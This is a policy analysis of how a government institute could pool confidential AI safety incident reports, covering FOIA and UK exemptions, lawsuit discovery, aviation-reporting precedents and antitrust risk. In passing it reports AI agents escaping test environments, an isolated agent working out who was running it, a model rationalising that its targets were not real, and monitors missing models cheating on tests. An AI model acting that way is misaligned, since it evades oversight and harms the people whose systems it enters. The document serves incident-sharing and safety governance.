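The institute's named reports give much more detail about individual models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes attacks on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use. The tests ran without the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

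Naming the models was sensible, because businesses need to know what attackers may soon be able to do, and the NCSC told them to reassess their resilience. OpenAI's competitors learned how well its models hack, including the cost of a typical break-in, but not much about making their own models safer. The institute should name models when outsiders have to prepare for what those models can do, and omit the names when the purpose is to help other developers fix a shared fault.

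### Test results and incident records

For both kinds of report, the institute chose the tests and ran them itself. It usually repeated each task in the Trends Report ten times per model, so it knew how many attempts each success rate was based on. With a developer's incident file, the institute knows the number of attempts only if the developer also supplies it.

The institute can repeat a surprising result in its own tests, but it often could not repeat a failure from inside a developer's business, where the model may have had access to private code, internal tools and staff messages. Analysts would have to rely on the developer's logs and ask about anything missing, and the developer could refuse to answer.

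Incident records also describe people's conduct. A test can show that a model tries to get around a restriction, but the developer's account of an incident may add that a monitor raised an alarm, an engineer dismissed it, and the company kept the system running over the weekend. The institute's experience of leaving company names out of charts would help only modestly with such an account.

Some developers have already let the institute examine systems that the public never sees. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier AI companies use to watch AI agents working inside the company. To start a pool, the institute could ask the same companies for examples of misconduct that their monitors had missed, look for common causes, and send each company the lessons. It would need only a small set of records from companies it already works with, and its staff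 would know enough about the monitors to understand those records.

### Reasons for trust and for caution

The institute's technical reputation is probably its greatest advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic credit it with finding vulnerabilities in their models, so their engineers would have reason to expect something useful in return for their data. The institute also doesn't license models or fine companies. But Transformer notes that the institute feeds its knowledge into other regulatory regimes, so a promise not to use records to punish companies would have to bind those regulators too.

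Developers should be more worried about the institute's own security. In April 2026 it described an experiment in which staff put an AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated part of its research platform. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The Mythos 5 incident followed in July. On 1 October the institute described changes to its security and acknowledged that more work was needed. Its openness is reassuring, but it should keep any pool of rival developers' secrets on systems separate from those where it tests agents.

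Staff would also want AI models to help them read the records, and the best models belong to the contributors. Anthropic would be unlikely to want its incident files to pass through OpenAI's servers. The institute could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, though the results would be somewhat worse.

The institute's links to the intelligence services are a harder problem. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, which protects British networks but also breaks into foreign ones. A report of an unpatched flaw in widely used software could be useful for both. The institute should keep its connection to the NCSC, whose expertise is valuable, but the pool's rules should bar intelligence agencies from using contributors' records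 to attack anyone.

British economic policy could also affect the institute's judgement. In its press release on the Trends Report, the government called AI central to its "mission of national renewal" and hoped to use it for cleaner energy and more efficient public services. Ministers might therefore not welcome a finding that embarrassed a company about to invest in Britain. American developers might also suspect the institute of favouring Google DeepMind, a London-based company from which it recruited some of its early leaders. An independent board with seats for several developers would make favouritism harder to hide.

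The institute has also published research with Irregular, whose misconfigured tests let several companies' models onto the internet in 2026. That research was on a different subject, but a research partner of Irregular should not decide whether a warning names Irregular.

### The September request

In September 2026 the White House showed that it could easily interrupt the institute's access to American models. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* on 9 September that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the British testers. Anthropic said that only some US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

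On 24 September Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Sean Cairncross, who runs that office, was also helping to manage the US center.

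A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. That is a reasonable aim when a model can find software flaws faster than people can fix them. The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, American testers must have finished with Anthropic's earlier models in time for the institute to test them too.

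According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the restriction, but representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before its release, which is firmer evidence that OpenAI, at least, could share models early again.

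Anthropic had more reason than any other developer to want a safety body outside Trump's control, yet it appears to have complied with the request. It may have had little choice, since the US government had restricted its models earlier in the year. A pool in London could lose its most important contributors in the same way, even if British law didn't change and the institute did nothing wrong.

The September request covered models, not incident records, but the official's argument would apply equally to a record that described an unpatched flaw or a way around a safeguard. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force also said developers must report security incidents involving their models. If the US government insisted on seeing those reports before the UK did, the institute could still produce annual trends, but its urgent warnings might arrive too late.

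### Getting lessons across borders

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. Later that year they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

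The Kimi assessment appeared on the UK institute's website in late July, several weeks after US officials told the US center to stop publishing its evaluations. The officials may have made an exception for a report unflattering to a Chinese company, or the halt may not have covered a partner's website. The UK institute might be able to publish a lesson that the US center could not, though probably not one that the White House strongly wanted to suppress.

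The partnership could also put contributors off. A developer that chose the UK institute to keep its records away from the White House would not want the institute to pass them to the Commerce Department. The institute would have to promise to share only finished, de-identified lessons with the US center, and the center would have to agree not to ask where they came from.

Wider cooperation has mostly been about how to test AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes from several countries. In a joint exercise in 2025, Singapore led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led work on cybersecurity. The participants were more interested in finding good ways to test AI agents than in the scores. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice. The UK institute agreed in May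 to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June.

The network would be poorly suited to keeping confidential records, because every extra government would give developers another set of officials to worry about. It would be better suited to agreeing what counts as an incident or a near miss, so that one country would not count 19 where another counted one for the same events. It could also pass finished warnings to testing companies and smaller developers that neither institute deals with directly.

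## Can the institutes keep safety data confidential and out of enforcement?

When a developer sends either institute a frank account of a failed safeguard, that account goes into a government file. Journalists can request the file, and anyone suing the developer can request the developer's own copy. Regulators, prosecutors, ministers and members of Congress may also want to read it. The institutes can promise confidentiality, but they can keep that promise only as far as the law allows.

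### Public records requests

A federal agency can refuse a request under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) only if one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information from outside the government that is "privileged or confidential".

From 1974, courts usually treated information as confidential only if its release would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information again. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* describes how *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) changed that. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much each of about 321,000 shops took in food-stamp payments. A trial judge found the claims of competitive harm speculative and ordered the release. The Supreme Court dropped the harm test and gave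 "confidential" its ordinary meaning. Information now qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

The court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. The Department of Justice tells agencies to look for one, and accepts that a long history of protecting similar records, for example, can imply it. The US center has no such history with incident reports, so a developer should get its assurance in writing.

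Voluntary safety reports already had some protection before the ruling. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington protected information that a company gave voluntarily and did not normally publish. That case, *Critical Mass*, concerned safety reports that a nuclear-industry body had given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a pool of AI safety data would contain similar material. A developer's near-miss reports would probably be protected too.

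Exemption 4 has weak spots, though. A developer loses protection for any details of an incident that it publishes. Agencies also look at general industry practice to decide what companies customarily keep private, so as OpenAI and Anthropic publish more accounts of their models' misbehaviour, a requester could argue that developers no longer treat such information as secret. Since 2016, an agency must also foresee some harm from releasing a record in order to withhold it, which may partly restore the old harm test.

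A record can remain confidential even if it is shared with other contributors. In an earlier case about FBI informants, the Supreme Court held that people can speak in confidence even if they know a limited number of others will learn what they said. The center could therefore send a detailed warning to five developers under a non-disclosure agreement and still have a good argument for refusing a journalist's request for it.

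#### Cooperative research agreements

A developer could get firmer protection by signing a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner contribute staff, equipment or other resources to a joint project. The U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements* forbids disclosure of a partner's trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which Exemption 4 allows but does not require an agency to withhold.

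The statute uses Exemption 4's definition of confidential information, so it does not cover records that fall outside the exemption. It also protects the results of joint work less strongly than the partner's own information. The laboratory may keep results secret for up to five years, or 30 if they take that long to reach the market. Five years is long enough for a warning about test environments, but this protection is optional, so a director could release the pooled findings.

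NIST has not published its testing agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether they qualify. To qualify, an agreement must commit both sides to specified research. The government has called some of the agreements memorandums, but the name matters less than that commitment. A developer that simply emailed an incident report to a contact at the center might not be covered.

#### The 2015 cybersecurity act

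The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection than Exemption 4 or a research agreement, but for a narrower kind of data. It covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", roughly the technical signs of attacks on computer systems or weaknesses in them, and the means of countering them. Under the U.S. Code, the government must withhold this information from the public "without discretion", and it is also exempt from state and local records laws.

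The act is in force until 11 December 2026. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived and extended it for short periods through funding bills. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure on social media companies.

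Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that existing sharing had not changed much, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share. An AI safety pool would have no existing sharing to build on.

Daniel also said that one could argue the act's definitions already cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add others, such as distillation attacks. That argument holds for only some of the 2026 incidents. The act would cover a software flaw that a model exploited to leave its test environment, because the flaw is a security vulnerability. Mythos 5's tendency to explain away signs that its targets were real is not a security vulnerability. A prompt that gets a model to help with a biological weapon isn't one either, because the attacker has not endangered anyone's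 computer system.

Even for data it covers, the act is poorly suited to a confidential pool, because officials who receive an indicator must pass it to the other designated federal agencies, automatically or as quickly as is practicable. Such sharing makes sense for an attacker's internet address, which every agency should block. But a developer that sends the center an account of its own mistakes would not want it passed to other agencies.

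#### The British exemptions

Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone in the world can request the UK institute's records, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would have to answer. If the department refuses, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure, and either side can then appeal to a tribunal.

Section 41 exempts information that the department received from somebody else if that person could sue for breach of confidence over its release. A signed agreement would help to show this. The exemption is absolute, so the department does not have to weigh the public interest separately. But the public interest still matters indirectly, because a court hearing a claim for breach of confidence would consider whether it justified disclosure.

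Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. The department must still release the information if the public interest in disclosing it is at least as strong as the public interest in withholding it. Disclosing that a safeguard against biological misuse had failed would hurt the developer commercially, but the public has an obvious interest in knowing about the failure.

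Section 24 exempts information that the department must withhold to safeguard national security. This exemption too requires a public-interest test, although a minister can sign a certificate that makes the need for it hard to challenge. Section 24 would suit a report of an unpatched flaw in hospital software, but not a report that a monitor had missed a model cheating on its tests. Section 23 exempts information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies, including GCHQ and therefore the NCSC, without a public-interest test. Advice from the NCSC about a developer's report would be exempt, but the report itself would not become exempt just because the NCSC had read it.

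Together these exemptions would probably protect most raw submissions in Britain. De-identified findings are more exposed to disclosure, because it is harder to show that release would betray or damage a company nobody can identify, but the institute would want to publish many of them anyway. Technical warnings that could help attackers would be more difficult, because the institute could rely on the national security exemption only if the danger were serious enough.

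### Lawsuits

FOIA exemptions apply to records the government holds. In an American lawsuit, each side can also make the other produce relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. A company can withhold documents covered by a legal privilege, such as the one for advice from its lawyers, but a confidentiality agreement does not create a privilege.

#### Cali and Lexington

In December 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. In the lawsuits that followed, American refused to hand over 23 documents from its Safety Action Partnership, an early scheme for pilots to report safety problems. The airline claimed a privilege for "self-critical analysis", which some courts had recognised as protecting organisations' candid reviews of their own conduct.

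Judge Marcus (1997) rejected that argument in *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995*. He reasoned that the privilege protected in-house reviews, and American had shared these reports with the FAA and the pilots' union. An AI developer would have the same difficulty, since it joins a pool to share its reports with others.

But Marcus then created a limited privilege for ASAP reports. He accepted that pilots would be less candid if plaintiffs could use their reports, and he thought the plaintiffs would lose little, because most of the reports would not exist without the programme. The plaintiffs could still obtain a document if they showed a specific need for it and could not get the information elsewhere. Marcus would read the documents privately before deciding.

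Other courts did not follow him. In August 2006 a Comair jet crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, after its crew took off from the wrong runway. The victims' lawyers wanted Comair's ASAP reports to find out whether managers had known of unsafe conditions, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) describes how Comair failed in its attempt to withhold them. The airline admitted that Congress had created no privilege for such reports, but asked the court to read one into the 1996 statute that stops the FAA from publishing safety data submitted voluntarily, arguing that the programme would "wither and die" without a privilege.

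The court replied that Comair should take that argument to the FAA or Congress. The statute was meant to prevent release to the general public, and giving reports to the plaintiffs under a confidentiality order was not a public release. The FAA's regulation, issued after the Cali ruling, also allowed disclosure when a court ordered it.

The same dispute arose after the Colgan Air crash of 2009, when plaintiffs asked for all of Colgan's ASAP reports since 2005. In *In re Air Crash Near Clarence Center, New York*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York followed the Lexington ruling. It pointed out that Congress had created a privilege for cockpit voice recordings and could have done the same for ASAP reports.

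#### Did the rulings stop people reporting?

The head of the pilots' union warned that the Lexington ruling could destroy ASAP nationwide. The judge dismissed such warnings, comparing them to clashing cymbals, as Claims Journal's *Aviation Officials Say Kentucky Ruling Could Jeopardize Safety Reporting* (2008) reported. Comair handed over its reports in March 2008, according to AIN (2008). The programme survived, and pilots were still using it to report close calls near Washington in the years before the 2025 collision.

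Some pilots may have written less candidly after 2008, and nobody would have a record of what they left out. But the prediction of collapse was wrong, and similar predictions from AI companies deserve some scepticism.

AI developers have a better case for confidentiality than the airlines had. A pilot who files an ASAP report is protected from punishment, and the airline pays if there is a lawsuit. When an AI developer reports a near miss, the company making the admission would also pay any damages. Its lawyers will read the report before it goes out, and they will know that a court ordered ASAP reports disclosed in the Lexington crash litigation.

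#### What a plaintiff could get from an AI developer

Suppose a developer tells the US center that one of its monitors missed a model's attempts to steal passwords. A year later the model steals a customer's passwords, and the customer sues. The customer can bypass the center and ask the developer for every report it has sent to a government safety body about the monitor. Under the reasoning in Lexington, the developer would probably have to hand them over. Sending the report to London instead would make little difference if the developer kept a copy in California.

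A developer might try to make its analysis privileged by having lawyers direct the investigation. But most federal appeals courts hold that once a company shows a privileged document to one government body, it can no longer withhold that document from plaintiffs. Under the 2015 cybersecurity act, giving threat indicators to the government does not waive any privilege, but no equivalent rule covers safety data unrelated to cybersecurity.

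Warnings from the pool could also hurt a developer in court. If the center had told every developer in July to check its test environments for internet access, a plaintiff harmed in September could use the notice to prove that the developer knew of the danger. This gives developers a good reason to act on warnings, but a cautious lawyer might advise them not to receive any.

English courts also require parties to disclose relevant documents, and confidentiality alone does not exempt a document. A judge can limit who sees sensitive documents, and can order the institute to produce them even if the institute is not a party to the case. The government can object that disclosure would damage the public interest, but the judge decides whether that damage outweighs the needs of justice. English law is more favorable to companies on privilege, because a developer that showed the institute a privileged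 document in confidence and for a limited purpose would have a good chance of keeping the privilege against everyone else.

### Regulators and prosecutors

Exemption 4 does not limit what officials do with the records they hold. The research-agreement statute forbids "disclosure", which might stop the US center from giving a developer's report to the Federal Trade Commission. It is less clear that the statute would stop the center from showing the report to colleagues elsewhere in the Commerce Department, including those who handle export controls.

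The 2015 act bars federal, state and local authorities from using threat indicators given to the federal government to regulate a company's lawful activities or to take enforcement action over those activities. Authorities may use the indicators to help write rules on the security of information systems. This is a sensible compromise, because a regulator can learn from a report that a type of attack is common without punishing the company that reported it.

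Prosecutors have more freedom, because the U.S. Code lets the government use indicators to investigate and prosecute crimes including espionage, theft of trade secrets and offences under section 1030 of the criminal code, the main federal law against hacking. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all broke into other people's systems in 2026, and a prosecutor would start with section 1030. Its offences generally require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. A company whose model strayed out of a test could usually deny that, but its lawyers would still be reluctant to hand over the evidence.

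The Great American AI Act, the draft that would require developers to report serious incidents to the center, would instead give enforcers access to those reports. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that developers would have 15 days to report an incident and 24 hours to report an imminent risk. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports, and violations of the safety requirements could cost up to $1 million a day. Those terms may be right for compulsory reports of serious harm, but developers would soon stop contributing to a voluntary pool that shared its records with 50 attorneys general.

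British law has no equivalent of the 2015 act's ban on regulatory use. The institute could promise in a contract to keep a developer's report from regulators, and the developer could ask a court to enforce the promise, but the court might still allow disclosure in the public interest. In *Woolgar v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (1999), for example, the Court of Appeal let police pass a nurse's confidential interview to her professional regulator, even though they had not charged her.

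In both countries, regulators can also demand documents directly from the developer during an investigation. These regulators include the Federal Trade Commission in the United States, and the Information Commissioner and the Competition and Markets Authority in Britain. An institute's promise does not bind them, but it can still keep a voluntary report from starting an investigation, which is probably the protection developers want most.

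### Leaks and political demands

Under the federal Trade Secrets Act, an official who reveals confidential business information without legal authority can lose their job and spend up to a year in prison. A developer cannot sue the official for damages under the act, but it can ask a court to stop a planned release if it learns of the plan in time. Agencies normally warn companies before answering a FOIA request for their data, but a developer would get no such warning of a leak to a newspaper.

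The Trade Secrets Act is also a poor defence against requests from senior officials. An official may have legal authority to show a developer's report to a superior who has a plausible reason to see it. The White House already directs much of the center's work, so its director would find it hard to refuse such a request. The 2015 cybersecurity act requires federal agencies to be able to audit how officials handle threat indicators and to have sanctions for deliberate misuse, but no similar requirement covers other safety data.

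Congress can demand the records too. FOIA expressly does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, and a committee can subpoena either the center or the developer. Committees often agree to keep commercial secrets confidential, but they decide for themselves whether to do so.

The UK institute has no legal identity separate from its ministry, so the secretary of state can ask to see its files. The House of Commons can order ministers to produce papers, and an MP cannot be sued for reading a company's secrets aloud in the chamber. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some leaks a crime, but it covers fields such as defence, intelligence and international relations, and an ordinary account of a failed safeguard might fall outside them. A developer could sue for breach of confidence, but such a claim is much more useful for preventing a leak than for dealing with one that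 has already happened.

The institutes could reduce the danger by holding less data. Developers could delete their own names before sending a report, as airlines do, and keep the raw transcripts on their own servers, where the institute's analysts could inspect them. An insider might still guess which developer sent a report, but would have less evidence to prove it.

### What H.R. 9363 would change

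The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would write the US center's duties into law without making it a regulator. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would solve some of these problems with a short confidentiality clause, which protects any information that a "covered entity" gives the center's director to help carry out the center's duties.

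That is much broader than current law. The information does not have to be commercial or concern a cyber threat, so an account of a model's strange reasoning would qualify. A covered entity is any organisation, or group of organisations, able to develop or evaluate the AI systems in question, so testing companies such as Irregular could also report in confidence. The duties include assessing flaws that result from AI systems, and the director can add other duties that the center needs for its work.

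| | 2015 cybersecurity act | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|
| Public records requests | Exempt from federal, state and local laws | Exempt from FOIA, and no publication without the company's consent |
| Regulators | No regulation or enforcement, but may inform rules on information systems | No use to regulate a related activity of the company |
| Prosecutors | May use it for listed crimes | Not addressed |
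| Discovery in lawsuits | Not barred | Not barred |
| Existing legal privileges | Survive submission | Not addressed |
| Passing it to rival developers | Allowed, subject to the sharer's restrictions | Not addressed |
| Data submitted before the law expires | Stays protected | Not addressed |

The bill's ban on regulatory use binds federal, state, local and tribal governments. If it had been law in June 2026, Commerce probably could not have used a developer's own submission to justify export controls on that developer's model. Unlike the 2015 act, however, the ban does not mention enforcement, so a state attorney general could argue that suing a company for past conduct is not regulating it. Congress could prevent that argument by copying the 2015 act's wording on enforcement.

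A larger omission is protection from discovery in court. After Lexington, a judge would probably notice that Congress had exempted these records from FOIA and limited their use by regulators but had written nothing about discovery, and could reasonably conclude that Congress had not meant to create a privilege.

The clause also doesn't restrict who else in government may read a submission. The director would have to consult the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office, and could share information with similar bodies abroad, such as the UK institute. The bill attaches no conditions to the information these bodies receive.

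The center could not publish a developer's information without consent, but passing it privately to four rivals might not count as publication. A developer would therefore need a contract to stop the center from sharing the developer's raw records, while the center would want express permission to share the lessons from them. The bill provides neither the restriction nor the permission, and it directs the center to support exchanges between private organisations and federal agencies, not among developers.

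The director would have 180 days to define which AI systems the law covers, and until that definition was issued, nobody could be certain who counted as a covered entity. The section would expire five years after enactment. Unlike the 2015 act, it has no clause to keep earlier submissions protected after it expires, so a journalist could ask for them again then.

The bill also became less clear in committee. The original text, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), said the bill did not change any duty to report information to the authorities. The substitute drops that sentence. A court probably still wouldn't let a company escape a state reporting law by sending the same facts to the center first, but Congress should restore the sentence.

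Jay Obernolte introduced the bill, H.R. 9363, on 18 June 2026 with Democratic and Republican co-sponsors (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The House Science Committee voted 29–0 to send it to the full House (*Full Committee Markup*). The committee approved a companion bill, H.R. 9333, by the same margin. That bill would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws and keep a national database of them. In August PolicyRisk still listed H.R. 9363 as in committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The unanimous vote suggests that confidentiality for voluntary reports is not very controversial, at least while the bill leaves plaintiffs' rights unchanged.

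### Does secrecy shield negligence?

A privilege against discovery would be more controversial, because it could help a careless company hide what it knew. The Cali victims' lawyers argued that if an airline could report every incident through a confidential programme, plaintiffs might never be able to prove that the airline had been warned of a hazard.

Supporters of confidential reporting usually reply that the protection covers the report but not the underlying facts. A plaintiff could not demand an engineer's letter to the institute, but could demand the server logs and question the engineer under oath about what happened.

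This argument is convincing when there is a victim. Hugging Face had its own logs of the intrusion into its systems, and OpenAI had transcripts whether or not it reported anything. The argument is less convincing for near misses. Marcus observed that the minor errors and hazards in ASAP reports would typically have gone unrecorded without the programme. He treated this as a reason to protect the reports, since plaintiffs were no worse off than if nobody had written them. But it also means the report may be the only evidence, and protecting it would then hide the facts too.

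AI developers keep better records than pilots do, because a model's actions usually leave a transcript. But a plaintiff would have to know what to look for among hundreds of millions of transcripts, and the developer might delete them before anyone sued. Transcripts also don't show what the company knew, and to win punitive damages, a plaintiff may need to prove that managers knew a safeguard was failing and kept the model running. The report to the institute could be the clearest proof of that. Marcus noted that earlier ASAP reports might similarly show that American had known of hazards at Cali.

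The reply therefore holds only if the law keeps the underlying facts obtainable. Congress has already tried something like this for cyber incidents. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, whose text CustomsMobile reproduces, reports to the government are exempt from FOIA and do not waive any privilege. The act also shields from discovery the reports and any documents a company created solely to prepare them. Plaintiffs can still seek everything else, including logs and internal messages.

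Congress could apply the same rule to voluntary AI safety reports and require developers to preserve the logs and messages behind anything they report. Parliament could do the same for the UK institute. If a developer has lost or destroyed those records, a judge should be able to order the report released. This exception is narrower than the one in Cali because a developer could keep its report private by preserving the records. Under the Cali exception, a company could not know in advance whether a judge would think the plaintiff's need great enough.

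## Would sending data through a government institute remove the antitrust risk?

Sending safety data through an institute would remove part of the antitrust risk, which is the reason developers most often give for not sharing such data with each other. A developer risks little by sending an incident report to a body that does not compete with it. The risk grows when the institute sends information to the developer's rivals, and depends on what that information is. If the rivals then agree to delay a model, the institute's involvement will hardly protect them.

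### From the developer to the institute

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements that restrain trade. If Anthropic tells the US center that a safeguard has failed, and the center doesn't share the report, Anthropic's competitors learn nothing that could lead them to compete less aggressively.

American companies are also free to lobby the government together. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railways had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt truckers. In *Pennington* (1965), it applied the same principle to coal companies and a union that had lobbied the executive branch. OpenAI and Google could therefore jointly ask the US center to set up a pool, even if they hoped the pool would give them an advantage over smaller rivals.

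But this principle protects requests for government action. A developer that sends the center a report so it can forward the lessons is not obviously requesting anything, and a court might treat the center as a messenger between competitors. A simpler and safer argument for developers is that telling a non-competitor about a fault does not restrain trade.

Developers would lose that protection if they agreed with each other on what to report. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on pollution controls to keep any of them from installing the equipment before the others. The carmakers settled. AI developers could agree to keep an embarrassing type of failure out of the pool, or to stop advertising that their safeguards are better than their rivals'. The institute should set the reporting rules, and each developer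 should decide alone what to submit under them.

### From the institute to the developers

American courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to benefits. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which Felstead describes as weighing benefits to competition against harms. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for instance by improving their products, and the plaintiff can reply that a less harmful arrangement would have achieved the same benefits.

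Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, even when the information includes prices. A notice that developers should check whether their test machines can reach the internet would probably pass the first stage of that test, because it seems unlikely to reduce competition.

Safety data that reveals developers' costs would be riskier. Suppose an institute reported that developers use an average of 2% of their computing power to monitor their models. A developer that uses 5% might decide that this is more than it needs and cut back, which could make its models less safe. The institute would do better to report which monitoring methods fail.

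A third party can also be the hub of an unlawful agreement, with the competitors as its spokes. Courts generally look for a "rim" too, meaning evidence that the competitors agreed with each other, not just with the hub. In the 1990s, Toys "R" Us persuaded toy manufacturers to stop selling certain toys to discount warehouse clubs. Each manufacturer wanted to know that its competitors would do the same, and the retailer provided that evidence by passing assurances between them. In 2000, a federal appeals court upheld the finding of an illegal agreement.

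An institute that collects reports and sends out warnings does not create the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, which is an agreement among the competitors themselves. An official would create one by calling each developer to say that the others will hold back their models if it does the same.

Sending data through a government institute would do little to reduce the developers' antitrust risk. The Sherman Act does not apply to federal agencies, so nobody could sue the US center under it, but the companies would not share that immunity. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised those officials to grant any. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports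 on a proposal to convene the AI industry on cyber defence. An official invitation to such a meeting would help show that the companies had a legitimate reason to attend, but it would not excuse a conversation there about prices or launch dates.

### The safety zone that no longer exists

The American agencies used to give companies more precise guidance. In a 1996 policy statement on health care, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described surveys of prices and wages that they would not normally challenge. A third party, such as a government agency, had to run the survey. The data had to be more than three months old. At least five organisations had to contribute to each statistic, none could account for more than 25% of it, and the results could not allow readers to work out what any one of them had reported. Lawyers in other industries came to rely on the same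 conditions.

Suppose five developers supply 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8% of the incidents behind a statistic. Five contributors are just enough, but the largest share exceeds the 25% limit, so the statistic fails. To bring that share down to 25%, new contributors would have to add 40 incidents for every 100 that the five already supply.

The institute could instead weight the five companies' incident rates equally, so that each accounted for 20% of the average. This might have satisfied the limit on shares, but the agencies would still have asked whether readers could identify the contributors, and identification is hard to prevent with only five.

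Companies whose exchange failed these conditions had to defend it under the rule of reason if somebody challenged it, but the failure did not itself make the exchange illegal. The conditions also concerned prices and wages, so they were stricter than a notice about a broken test environment would need.

The Justice Department withdrew the policy statement in February 2023, calling it too permissive on information sharing, and the FTC followed in July. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they considered outdated, according to Felstead. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against that withdrawal, now chairs the FTC, so the agency may be willing to write new guidelines.

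The agencies asked for public comments on a replacement, and several research organisations urged them to cover AI. Just Security reported that the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by August 2026, and antitrust specialists were still asking for some in November.

### The Agri Stats case

Agri Stats, an Indiana company, collected figures from most large American meat processors and sold them back as reports. The Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) reproduces the complaint in which the Justice Department and six states accused the company of breaking Section 1. They called its reports "loosely anonymized". Agri Stats gave processors lists of participating companies and plants, and sometimes reported on a product category with only two contributors. In 2009 the head of one chicken company told investors he had seen from the data that "nobody's going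 to ramp up" production.

The governments' economic expert estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% after processors stopped using the reports. Agri Stats settled the case, so the governments never had to prove these figures to a jury.

The parties filed the proposed settlement in May 2026, and on 18 May the court ordered Agri Stats to follow its terms while approval is pending. A 60-day public comment period began on 5 June. After that, according to the Justice Department, the court may approve the settlement if it finds it to be in the public interest.

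Private lawsuits have continued alongside the government's. In August, Martin (2026) reported in *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* that chicken consumers had asked a court for final approval of their own settlement with Agri Stats, after ten years of litigation. In October, a federal judge in Illinois let some turkey buyers take claims against Tyson and another company to trial and ruled for other defendants, according to Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*. The following month, a judge approved about $90 million in settlements involving six turkey producers, according to PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026).

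These companies exchanged prices and production figures, which affect competition far more directly than an account of how a model escaped from a test. The case is therefore weak evidence that a safety pool would be illegal, but much stronger evidence that using an intermediary and removing some names will not prevent companies from being sued.

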